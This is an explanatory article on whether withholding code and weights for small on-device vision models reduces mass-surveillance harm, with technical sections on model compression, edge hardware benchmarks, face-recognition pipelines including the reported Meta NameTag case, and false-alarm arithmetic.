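# Small On-Device Vision Models and Mass Surveillance: Does Withholding Code and Weights Help?

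## Small vision models, mass surveillance and restricted release

A small on-device vision model is a program that recognises things in images and runs on the camera, phone or pair of glasses that captured them, without a remote server. Engineers use such models to turn down the heating in empty rooms, spot poachers and inspect factory parts. The same models could help a government or company monitor a crowd. Some researchers who anticipate this withhold their code or trained models, or release them only to applicants who pass a check, while others publish everything.

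*REN* (Khosla, TV and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Illinois, describes a module that turns an image into a few dozen summaries, roughly one per object. The module is about 60 times faster than the fastest earlier method of its type (0.029 seconds per image against 1.79) and needs about a thirty-fifth of the memory. The group expects these savings to bring good image understanding to phones and other modest hardware. It also warns that efficient tracking of objects in video could serve mass surveillance. In response, it advises anyone who deploys the module to be open about it, keep a human involved and explain how it fails. The group then published the code and the trained models. However, it measured the module's speed on a server graphics card and left out the much larger image encoder that the module depends on, so it has not yet shown that the full system can run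 on a camera.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) decided differently in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, which describes a system that identifies people by the way they walk. They list covert or indiscriminate surveillance as its first risk. They promise a research-only licence that forbids surveillance, approval of each request for access, and revocation for anyone who breaks the terms. Yet in the required conference checklist, they also write that the code will be open to all if the paper is accepted. The two promises are compatible if the restrictions cover only the trained model, but the group does not specify this important detail.

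### Code, weights and training data

A vision model takes in an image as a grid of numbers and performs a long series of calculations on it. The output may be a label such as "person", a box around each face, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that lets a computer compare one face or body with another. The calculations depend on the model's weights, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines as the numerical values a model has learned during training.

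To train a model, a developer feeds it many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the developer freezes the weights. Running the model, which engineers call "inference", means passing a new image through the frozen weights to get an answer. Training happens once or occasionally, usually on a powerful computer, while the device runs the model for every image it analyses.

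In *TinySSL*, Wilson (2026) trained a model with 396,000 weights to imitate a public model with 22 million. Training took two to three hours on one consumer graphics card. The finished model works without the larger one. It takes up 378 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo, and runs on microcontrollers, the cheap chips found in sensors and appliances. Two general-purpose chips took 6.75 and 26.1 seconds per image. A third, with circuits built for this kind of arithmetic, completed the main part of the calculation in under a hundredth of a second.

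To run a model, a user needs the weights and the small part of the code that defines the model's calculations and prepares the images. Developers often pack both into a single file. The user does not need the training code or training data.

Rebuilding a model instead requires the training code or a description good enough to rewrite it, the original data or something similar, and computing time, but not the old weights. Withholding the training code therefore does little to hinder someone who only wants to run the model if the weights are public. If a group publishes the code and withholds the weights, that person has to train the model first, which in Wilson's case would take an afternoon.

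Data can cost more than computing. In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) assembled almost six million images for training models that run on microcontrollers to detect whether a person is in view. They paid $7,000 for workers to check the labels on about 70,000 images, and estimate that checking the whole training set would have cost around $600,000. They put the images, code and trained models online for anyone to use, so other developers of person detectors can avoid most of that expense.

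Publishing a method also reveals part of the code. In the NeurIPS checklist for *BiHashFormer*, whose model finds people in extremely large photographs of public scenes, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) answered "no" when asked whether they provided open access to data and code. But their supplement prints the core operations as program text. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, does not require authors to publish code, but it does require some reasonable way for others to reproduce the results. Its checklist also names gated release as a possible protection against misuse, so authors who want to withhold something face conflicting norms.

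People can adapt published weights to new purposes, which according to NTIA typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. A general image model can become a face or licence-plate model this way, even if its developers didn't intend it.

### Mass surveillance and dual use

Mass surveillance is the systematic monitoring of a whole population or public space, without suspicion of any particular individual. Targeted surveillance begins with a person or group and a reason for watching them, as when detectives follow a suspect or a court allows a camera outside one address. Ordinary closed-circuit television fits neither description well. The camera records everybody, but usually nobody looks at the footage unless something has happened, and the system overwrites it after some days or weeks.

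Most of that footage has gone unwatched because watching it would take too many people. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of video a day. With one person per screen and eight-hour shifts, a city would need 3,000 people to watch it all. Software that analyses each frame removes this limit, so existing cameras can become a mass surveillance system. Such a system can monitor the whole space by following every passer-by from camera to camera without identifying them, and someone can attach names later.

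The line between targeted and mass surveillance is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Suppose the police use face recognition at a railway station to find one wanted man. The software has to compute an embedding for every face that passes and compare it with his. Whether this counts as mass surveillance depends largely on what happens to the other people's data and how long the search goes on.

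Dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In person detection, the two uses can be very similar. *OpenVeil* (2026) presents a tool that protects privacy by finding the people in a video collection and blurring them before the owners publish it. A system for following people would also start by finding everybody. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes wildlife cameras that send alerts in real time, where even the same deployment can serve both purposes. An alert that brings rangers to a poacher may also bring them to a resident collecting firewood. The paper adds that analysing the images on site determines where the data go, but not what people use them for.

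### The range of release choices

NTIA describes openness as a spectrum, in which developers can release different components to different people at different times. The main positions on that spectrum for a small vision model are listed below.

| Choice | What an outsider gets | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Code and weights, often data too, for almost any purpose | Very little |
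| Restrictive licence | The same files, with terms that forbid certain uses | Object or sue, if a breach comes to light |
| Partial publication | Some components, such as code without weights | Decide later about the rest |
| Staged release | More components, or wider access, as time passes | Stop before the next stage |
| Gated release | The files, after screening and acceptance of terms | Turn applicants away; pursue those who break the terms |
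| Online service | Answers about images the user sends in, never the weights | Monitor use, limit it, block users |
| No release | At most a written description | Change course at any time |

Real releases combine these approaches. The *OpenVeil* developers publish their code under a permissive licence and their own small set of weights under Meta's terms. Anyone who wants to use those weights must get the large underlying model from Meta.

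A licence works only on people who respect it or fear a lawsuit. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) relies on a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA, to forbid biometric and privacy-invasive uses of its images and scripts. The standard text of that licence bars commercial use and requires people who share adapted versions to keep the same terms, but it contains nothing about biometrics. The ban therefore has to rest on wording that the developers add, and the bar on commercial use may not apply to a police force. NTIA says more generally that licences with behavioural rules can be hard to enforce.

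Gated release lets a developer decide who may download a model. After the download, the developer is in much the same position as with a licence, because nobody can recall a file that someone has copied. The gait researchers promise revocation, which can end a user's permission but cannot delete the user's copy. Small models are even harder to control. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands, but a 378-kilobyte file fits in an email and can run on a chip with no network connection.

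Only an online service gives the developer continuing control over a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a provider can identify the users of a hosted model, limit how much they use it and cut them off at any time, whereas models on users' own hardware are difficult or impossible to monitor. But a camera that sends every picture to the developer's server loses the advantages of running the model on the device, which are that raw images stay in the camera, radio transmission does not drain the battery, and the device works without a connection. Hosting offers the best oversight but is close to useless for this class of model, so the practical choice is between publishing, licensing, gating and withholding the model.

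Groups' release decisions do not follow the apparent danger very closely. *FunFace* (2026) presents a better way of training face recognition. Its developers concede that it may enhance surveillance, and they commit to releasing both code and trained models. Wilson names covert monitoring devices as a likely misuse, since a low-power chip can run unattended for a long time, but still concludes that the model needs no restrictions on its release. His stated reasons, that the model generates no images or text and that its training data were neither scraped nor sensitive, do not address covert monitoring. The *BiHashFormer* team, whose work detects people across whole public scenes, marked the question about safeguards "not applicable" without explanation. By contrast, *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), which concerns finding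 traces of lost people in forests, lists the absence of any released model among its safeguards and names surveillance as a prohibited use.

### Two claims

The case for holding back a small vision model rests on the claims that small models make mass surveillance materially easier and that withholding code and weights materially reduces the resulting harm. "Materially" has to mean enough to change what some operator does, such as whether a city analyses its camera footage, how many cameras it includes, or how soon it starts.

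The claim that easier deployment lowers the barrier to surveillance is plausible, but researchers assert it more often than they measure it. *V-LUMEN* (2026), which adds an external memory to models that handle both images and text, is typical. It makes this claim but acknowledges that it has not yet measured such deployments. Available timings are mixed. The *BiHashFormer* model needs 11.1 seconds on a widely used edge computer to find the people in a test image (about 25,000 by 16,000 pixels on average). That is fast enough to count a crowd several times a minute but poor for following anyone, since a person walking at an ordinary pace covers some 15 metres between results. Models that are easy to run are a threat only where they are also good enough for the job, and Wilson's far smaller model scored under 8 out of 100 on a test of locating objects.

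The second claim depends on the first, since withholding small models can reduce the harm only if they add to it. But the first can be true and the second false. For example, a transit authority might want a minute-by-minute count of the people on each platform but be unwilling to pay staff to do it. Small models make this affordable, so the first claim holds here. If one research group then withholds its new person detector, the authority can still monitor the platforms by downloading one of the *Wake Vision* models or buying a camera with a built-in detector.

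A refusal to release code or weights should therefore be judged by its marginal effect, which is the difference it makes given everything else an operator can get. NTIA reasons this way about large general-purpose models, asking what a future release would add to the weights already in circulation. Its analysis covers models of at least ten billion parameters, a threshold about 25,000 times the size of Wilson's model, but the same reasoning applies to small models. NTIA also cautions that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more. A refusal can have a large marginal effect when no substitute comes close. This might be true for a time of a system that recognises people by their walk from cameras too distant to show a face.

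## How a vision model is made small enough to run on a camera

A model has to fit in a device's memory and process each image before the result is out of date. The microcontrollers that Wilson targets have 256 to 512 kilobytes of working memory, one or two megabytes of permanent storage and a 400 to 480 megahertz processor. Phones have far more memory, which *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) puts at 6 to 12 gigabytes, though a model has to share it with everything else on the phone.

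Engineers shrink a model by using layers that need less computation, training it to imitate a larger model, deleting weights, storing weights with fewer bits, or using software to search for a better design. Most small models combine several of these methods.

### Cheaper layers

Most compact vision models consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 values in size, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A colour image starts with three channels (red, green and blue), but layers inside the model may have hundreds, each holding a map of where some pattern occurs. In a standard convolution, every output channel has a separate filter for every input channel. With K × K filters, M input channels, N output channels and P positions, the layer needs this many multiplications:

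K² × M × N × P

A depthwise separable convolution does the same job in two steps. The depthwise step applies one K × K filter to each input channel on its own, which takes K² × M × P multiplications. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position, using 1 × 1 filters, which takes M × N × P. Dividing the total by the cost of the standard layer gives:

(K² × M × P + M × N × P) / (K² × M × N × P) = 1/N + 1/K²

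For 3 × 3 filters and 256 output channels, this comes to 0.004 + 0.111, or about 11.5%. The layer therefore needs 8.7 times fewer multiplications and 8.7 times fewer weights. With 256 input channels, the number of weights falls from 589,824 to 67,840. The model loses some accuracy because the layer can no longer use a different spatial filter for each pair of input and output channels. MobileNet, a family of phone models that Google researchers published in 2017, made this layer popular.

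The pointwise step accounts for 97% of the weights that remain, so the next way to shrink the model is to use fewer channels. Halving them throughout a model cuts the weights and computation in the pointwise steps to a quarter. Wilson's model is a later MobileNet with 35% of the usual channels. When he raised this to 50%, accuracy on a test with 100 categories rose from 60.2% to 64.5%, but the number of weights rose from 396,000 to 700,000.

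Some ways of reducing a model's computation don't reduce its accuracy. *FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of face recognisers for phones. During training, some layers pass the image through a 3 × 3 filter, a 1 × 1 filter and a shortcut that leaves it unchanged, and then add the results. Since all of these operations are linear, the developers can pad the smaller filters with zeros after training and add everything into a single 3 × 3 filter, which gives the same output with less computation.

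The number of multiplications a model performs is a poor guide to its speed. On an iPhone 15 Pro, the largest model from Setyawan and colleagues took 0.71 milliseconds per face, while the older EdgeFace-XS took 5.82 milliseconds, though it does half as much arithmetic. Some operations involve few calculations but repeatedly move numbers in and out of memory, which can take a phone longer than the arithmetic.

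Designers can also remove work that happens after the layers have finished. Older versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, produce many overlapping boxes and then sort them to discard duplicates, which is slow on ordinary processors. YOLO26, released in January 2026, learns to produce one box per object, so it skips this step (Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues, 2026, *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*).

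### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The teacher's output for each image can be hundreds of numbers, instead of the single word in a human label, and these numbers include information about how similar the image is to others.

In Wilson's case, the teacher is DINO, a general image model from Meta. It turns each image into a list of 384 numbers. The student produces 1,280 numbers, which two temporary layers convert into 384 so that the lists can be compared. Training then minimises this quantity:

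(1 − cos θ) + 0.5 × D

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, so the first term is zero when they point in the same direction. D measures how much the student's intermediate results differ from the teacher's at three depths in the network and at each position in the image. Including D helps the student learn where things are as well as what they are. Wilson starts with lightly cropped and recoloured images and makes the changes stronger as training goes on, which added 3.4 percentage points to accuracy. After training, he discards the temporary layers.

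The student correctly classified 62.7% of images on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The same network reached 66.7% when Wilson trained it with human labels, and 44.5% with the best method that used neither labels nor a teacher. However, training with the teacher gave no advantage over that last method in locating objects. The recipe also worked poorly with more data. After training on a different set of 130,000 images, the student scored 24.0% on CIFAR-100, while an older distillation method reached 44.1%.

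Hashmi and colleagues distil a model using only the teacher's written answers, whereas Wilson's method requires access to the teacher's internal numbers. Their student is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. It has 460 million weights, and the teacher has 27 billion. The teacher questions the student, checks for mistakes, and writes explanations and harder questions on the student's weak topics. The developers keep an example only if it agrees with a trusted answer and the teacher can reach the same answer again from the image alone. Training on these examples and on public data raised the student's average score on 17 tests from 54.9 to 62.3 without adding any weights.

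Developers of large models also use distillation to offer smaller versions. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teams behind DINO's two successors distilled their largest models using the original training data. A separate project, Proteus, later distilled one of these successors with a hundredth of the data.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. A developer typically trains a model, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and trains a little longer so that the remaining weights can compensate. The developer may repeat the pruning and retraining several times.

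Deleting half the weights this way does not halve the file, because the file also has to record which weights were deleted. In a model with 386,000 one-byte weights, the remaining half takes up 193,000 bytes and a map with one bit per original weight adds about 48,000, so the file shrinks by 37.5%. The model may not run any faster either, because many chips multiply numbers in fixed blocks, including the zeros left in place of deleted weights. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026), which compares small computers for running language models, warns that the benefits of such sparse models depend on support from the software and the chip.

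Developers can avoid both problems by removing whole channels. This leaves an ordinary, narrower model that any chip can run faster, but it usually reduces accuracy more for the same number of deleted weights.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.635 and 0.635. An 8-bit whole number can range from −127 to 127, so the developer picks a step of 0.005 and stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, which stands for 0.125. Rounding changes each weight in the layer by at most 0.0025.

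Wilson counts 386,000 weights in the part of the model that goes onto the chip. At 32 bits (four bytes) each, they take up about 1.5 megabytes, which would fill most or all of a microcontroller's permanent storage. At 8 bits each, they take up about 378 kilobytes.

The effect on speed is less predictable. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, ran a small YOLO26 detector on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a palm-sized Nvidia computer. They compared PyTorch, a general framework for training and running models, with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for adapting finished models to its chips. These are their results for finding mangoes:

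| Software and precision | Images per second | Energy per image (joules) | Accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 32 bits | 27.3 | 0.479 | 72.3 |
| PyTorch, 16 bits | 27.2 | 0.395 | 72.3 |
| TensorRT, 32 bits | 51.4 | 0.287 | 72.1 |
| TensorRT, 16 bits | 74.6 | 0.165 | 72.1 |
| TensorRT, 8 bits | 74.5 | 0.143 | 70.2 |

Better software nearly doubled the detector's speed while it still ran at 32 bits. Going from 32 to 16 bits saved energy with both tools but raised the speed only with TensorRT. Going down to 8 bits saved a little more energy but made the detector no faster. It also lowered accuracy by two points, and by nearly four on strawberries.

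Some chips, such as Google's Coral accelerator, a plug-in chip for running small models, work only with 8-bit whole numbers. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes an 8-bit detector running on a Coral attached to a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer popular with hobbyists.

Larger models need even fewer bits per weight to fit in memory. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about 2.2 billion weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take up 8.7 gigabytes, more than the 8 gigabytes of main memory on either of the boards the group used. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.1 gigabytes.

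### Automated architecture search

The best number of layers, number of channels and filter sizes depend on the chip, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Three filter sizes and three channel counts for each of 20 layers give about 12 quintillion designs. Architecture search automates the choice. The software usually discards designs that would exceed the chip's memory or time limit, then estimates the accuracy of the rest. To avoid training each one from scratch, it can train one large network that contains all the candidates and test parts of it. Wilson cites MCUNet, a 2020 project that used architecture search to fit models into microcontroller memory.

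Many developers manage without it. The four FaceLiVTv2 models share one sequence of layers and differ only in their number of channels.

### Measurements on real devices

The table below shows what current models achieve on different hardware. The prices come from Renney and colleagues and cover the boards, without a camera or housing.

| Hardware | Task | Time or speed | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
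| STM32H7 microcontroller | Compute an embedding of an image | 6.75 s | – | Wilson |
| ESP32-S3 microcontroller | Same | 26.1 s | – | Wilson |
| MAX78000 microcontroller with neural accelerator | Same, convolutions only | 9.6 ms | – | Wilson |
| Raspberry Pi 5 ($223) | Detect objects | 7.5 images/s | – | Ranjan and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 ($223) | Answer a question about an image | 22.8 s | 9.2 W | Liao and colleagues |
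| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator ($452) | Same | 9.7 s | 6.6 W | Liao and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super ($305) | Same | 5.6 s | 13.5 W | Liao and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super ($305) | Detect objects | 67–75 images/s | about 12 W | Dimitrovski and colleagues |
| iPhone 15 Pro | Compute an embedding of a face | 0.43–0.71 ms | – | Setyawan and colleagues |
| Pixel 9 phone | Begin an answer about an image | 6.1 s | – | Hashmi and colleagues |

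Wilson's model is small but would be of little use for watching a street. He tested it as a detector on ten categories from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and it scored 7.7% on a measure called mAP@50. Under this measure, a box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The score combines how many objects the model finds with how many false alarms it raises, averaged over the categories. Training the same network with human labels raised the score only to 9.8%. Wilson shrank the photographs to 128 × 128 pixels, so a person filling a tenth of the picture's width would be about 13 pixels wide. Deciding whether anyone is in view is an easier task, and the *Wake Vision* models do it on similar chips.

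Detectors for larger boards are much more capable. The speeds in the table come from tests on fish and fruit. They should roughly hold for detecting people, because the software resizes every image to the same dimensions before the model processes it, but the accuracy figures do not.

A detector is also only one part of a working system. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) points out that on small boards the detector is not always the slowest part, so its speed does not predict the speed of the whole system. Dimitrovski and colleagues therefore timed the full process of decoding video, detecting fruit, tracking it between frames and counting it. The Jetson processed 45 to 54 frames per second and kept up with 30-frame-per-second video without dropping any frames, but its counts were off by 6% to 52%, depending on the camera's angle and movement. A fixed camera watching people poses a different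 problem, but the result shows that a system can process video in real time and still lose track of objects.

None of this requires a new camera. The conveyor-belt system takes its video from an ordinary network camera made by Hikvision, a large Chinese manufacturer. The model runs on a small computer connected to the camera by cable, and the system delivers results within 70 to 90 milliseconds.

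Face recognisers have become tiny and accurate, at least on good photographs. The FaceLiVTv2 models have between 2.9 and 8.5 million weights. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether two photographs show the same person, they are right 99.6% to 99.8% of the time. The best large model in the comparison scored 99.9%. Results are far worse on TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces closer to what a distant camera captures. The small models rank the right person first in only 46% to 50% of TinyFace searches. A model that needs about 26 times as much arithmetic as the largest of them reached 70%, partly because it was specially trained for low-resolution images. The timings also exclude finding and aligning each face.

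Vision-language models are the newest models to run on this hardware. They can answer questions that nobody anticipated when training them, such as whether someone is carrying a ladder. Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 25 tasks, including counting objects, naming colours and reading signs, and it got 60% to 64% right. Without an accelerator, heat began to slow the Raspberry Pi after 14 to 17 minutes, and it lost about a quarter of its speed, even with a fan in a 20 °C room. Conditions would be harsher in a sealed camera housing in the sun. With the accelerator, the board stayed below 56 °C and kept its speed.

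Much of a vision-language model's delay can come from the number of pieces it divides an image into. The standard version of Hashmi and colleagues' model divides a 512 × 512 image into 1,088 pieces and takes 138 seconds to begin answering on a Pixel 9. A version that uses 64 pieces takes 6.1 seconds, and its average score is less than a point lower.

### What each class of hardware can do in real time

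Video usually runs at 25 or 30 frames per second, so a model that processes every frame has 33 to 40 milliseconds for each one. Surveillance often needs fewer frames, as long as the next result arrives before the person being followed has moved far or mixed with others.

A microcontroller without an accelerator is too slow to follow anyone. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 9 metres between results on the faster of Wilson's two general-purpose chips and 37 metres on the slower one. These chips can check a scene from time to time or wake a more powerful device. An accelerator brings the main calculation up to video speed, but the model still has to fit in very little memory. The image encoder that Khosla and colleagues' module depends on has 85.8 million weights and would need about 86 megabytes at 8 bits per weight, which a phone can hold but which is dozens of times too much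 for a microcontroller.

A plain Raspberry Pi 5 can follow people in a quiet scene, because at 7.5 images per second a walker moves only about 19 centimetres between results. Following people would be harder in a crowd where paths cross. The detector also probably leaves little processor time for recognising faces.

The Jetson can detect and track at full video speed with time to spare. Setyawan and colleagues measured about 5.4 milliseconds per face for their largest model on a bigger Jetson. At that rate, computing one embedding for each new arrival would take about a tenth of that computer's time if 20 people arrived per second. The cheaper Jetson would need longer. Away from a socket, power is a tighter limit than computing speed, since a device drawing 12 watts empties a 50-watt-hour laptop battery in about four hours.

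The fastest face recognition in the table runs on phones, so they can compute embeddings fast enough to match faces in live video. It is harder to get a clear enough view of each face and to manage the heat and battery drain from running the camera continuously.

None of these devices can run a vision-language model on every frame. But most of the processing time goes into generating the answer, and the test answers averaged about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). Based on Liao and colleagues' timings, a one-word answer would take about 0.8 seconds on the Jetson and 2.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi with the Hailo accelerator. An operator could therefore run a detector continuously and run the larger model only when someone new appears, which would work at a quiet doorway but not at a busy station entrance.

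## How video is turned into a searchable record of people

A surveillance system needs several programs working in sequence to recognise a passer-by. One finds the people in each frame, another prepares each face, a third turns the face into an embedding, and database software then looks for similar embeddings. In June 2026, outside analysts found a complete but inactive system of this kind in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. The system, which Meta called NameTag internally, has three models that take up about 100 megabytes in total.

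### From a frame to an embedding

Suppose a woman walks past a camera. In each frame, a detector draws a box around her body, her face or both. The security analyst Buchodi (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* that NameTag's detector detects only faces and takes up 3.4 megabytes.

The detector processes each frame separately, so ten seconds of video at 25 frames per second can produce 250 unconnected boxes for the same woman. A tracker links these boxes into a single track. It predicts from her earlier movement where her box will be in the next frame, then pairs the predictions for everyone in view with the new boxes that overlap them most. At an ordinary walking pace she moves less than 6 centimetres between frames, so the right box is usually obvious. Unmatched boxes start new tracks, and a track ends when no box has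 matched it for a while. Trackers make most of their mistakes when people cross paths or disappear behind something like a van, so many trackers also compare people's appearance.

Tracking lets the system count the woman once and use her clearest frame. Corsight Apollo 4, a commercial system for live face recognition, groups consecutive frames of a person into an "appearance". The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). For each appearance in the test, the software saved the start and end times, a picture of the face, the most similar face on the watchlist and a score for the match.

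Next, an aligner crops the face and puts it in a standard position. It typically finds a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture to bring them into the positions the recogniser requires. NameTag's aligner is only 117 kilobytes. Alignment can straighten a tilted head but cannot recover the side of a face turned away from the camera.

The recogniser then computes the embedding, which is a list of numbers. NameTag's recogniser takes up 96 megabytes and outputs 2,048 numbers per face. Developers train recognisers to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The model learns a general way of telling faces apart, so it can recognise someone who was not in its training data from a single stored photograph. Buchodi traced NameTag's recogniser to SFace, a published design whose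 public version takes up about 40 megabytes and outputs 128 to 512 numbers.

### Cosine similarity and the match threshold

To compare two embeddings, a and b, most systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a when the list is treated as an arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With only two numbers per face, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0. NameTag scales every embedding to a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1 and each comparison takes 2,048 multiplications and a sum.

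Two photographs of the same person almost never score exactly 1, because lighting, age and expression change the embedding. Some pairs of strangers score fairly high. The operator therefore sets a threshold, and the software reports a match only if the score reaches it. Raising the threshold prevents some false matches but makes the software miss more of the people the operator is looking for.

A threshold that suits one model may be meaningless for another. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). One recent algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118, and each score indicated a strong match on that algorithm's scale. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same photographs.

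Investigators can also search for a face without a threshold. The system ranks the stored faces by similarity, and they look through as many as they have time for. Live systems need a threshold because every passer-by has a closest match on the watchlist, whether or not they are on it.

### The NameTag case

Buchodi ran NameTag twice on a portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The first time, the app's face database was empty, so the app found no match and saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called "NameTagsPending", which survives a restart of the phone. Before the second run, Buchodi put one embedding in the database. The phone then displayed the message "Recognized Michel Foucault" and saved nothing.

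The saved embedding took up 8,192 bytes, or four for each of its 2,048 numbers. At that size, a million faces take up about 8 gigabytes without the pictures. That fits on a memory card but not in the working memory of many phones. Quantising the embeddings to one byte per number would reduce the total to 2 gigabytes. Comparing a new face with all million of them would then take about two billion multiplications, which a modern phone could do in well under a second.

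The folder of unmatched faces matters more for surveillance than the alert. A system that discards strangers' faces can only find people already on its list. If it keeps the embeddings of those faces, someone can add a name months later and find the earlier sightings.

Buchodi could not show that NameTag was active for ordinary users. The analyst had to start it by calling the app's code directly with the test photograph. An ordinary account had no visible way to use the feature, and the screen the notification was supposed to open did not exist. Buchodi also never observed Meta sending names or faces to the phone's database. The test showed that the software worked, but not that Meta had used it to identify anyone. *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Quintin, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, independently confirmed that the code was in the app.

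WIRED, which broke the story, found that more than 50 million phones had the app and that much of NameTag had been in it since January. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company could not answer questions about how NameTag would work because "the feature does not exist". Meta's chief technology officer called the reporting "incredibly misleading". The company declined to tell WIRED whether it had already built a database of face profiles, how long the app kept unrecognised faces or whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers.

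One day after the story, Meta released a version of its smart glasses app without the face recognition software, the alert or the folder for unmatched faces. Only fragments remained, such as a menu label and a link to a missing profile page. Meta denied that the timing was related to the story (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Meta could still bring the feature back, since the app had downloaded the three models from Meta's servers and could do so again.

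### Recognition without a face

A camera above a street often gets a poor view of faces. Operators can use other features, each of which needs different footage and different stored information.

| Method | What the camera has to capture | What the operator needs for comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A reasonably sharp view, preferably from the front | A photograph of the person | Distance, head angle, poor light |
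| Gait | The whole body over many frames | Earlier footage of the person walking | Darkness, changed clothes |
| Clothing and build | Most of the body in one frame | An earlier sighting, usually from the same day | Changed clothes, uniforms |
| Number plate | Readable characters | A list of plates or a vehicle register | Identifies the vehicle, not the driver |
| Text description | Most of the body, or the object described | Embeddings of the stored pictures | Many people fit the same description |

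The gait recogniser from Huang and colleagues compares how a person's silhouette changes over the walking cycle. Other software has to cut the silhouettes out of the video first. On Gait3D, a large collection of footage from outside the laboratory, the recogniser ranked the right person first in 76.3% of searches. On another collection, SUSTech1K, the figure was 91.1% for ordinary walking, 64.0% when people had changed clothes and 28.2% at night. The model has 59.1 million weights, few enough for a phone or a small computer, though the group did not test it on either.

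Clothing is less distinctive than a face but easier to see. A re-identification model computes an embedding from a picture of the whole body, and the system uses it to link tracks from different cameras. Knowing the distance between cameras narrows the search. If the next camera is 200 metres down the street, a walker should reach it in a little over two minutes, so the system only has to compare the new arrival with people who left the first camera's view at about the right time. Once any camera on the route gets a clear view of the person's face, the operator can attach a name to the entire route.

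Number plates can be searched as text, without embeddings. One model finds the plate and another reads the characters, which the system looks up in a list. A single misread character can match the plate to the wrong car, so systems often read it in several frames and keep the most common result. The camera needs a fast shutter to avoid blurring a moving vehicle, and many plate cameras use infrared light to work at night.

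Text search depends on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. When an operator types "man with a red rucksack", the software turns the phrase into an embedding and ranks the stored pictures by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to it. The camera system doesn't need a rucksack detector, and nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, but the system must compute and keep an embedding for every person it records.

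Newer systems can also describe what people do. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems that turn police body-camera video into a list of events and a transcript. All four processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds. On 27 publicly released recordings, the best system overall attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it listed were not supported by the footage. An investigator who searched only the resulting text could find reports of events that never happened. Police have not used this system, and the recordings are unusually difficult because news outlets tend to publish serious incidents.

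### False alarms in a crowd

Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people who pass are on the watchlist. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of passers-by on the watchlist, h is the hit rate (the chance that a listed person triggers an alert) and f is the chance that an unlisted person triggers one.

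Suppose that 100,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, so p is 0.0001. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the system correctly flags 9 people and wrongly flags about 100. Its precision is 8.3%, although it classifies about 99.9% of the people correctly. A perfect hit rate would add one correct alert. With the hit rate still at 90%, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 11,000 to make half the alerts correct.

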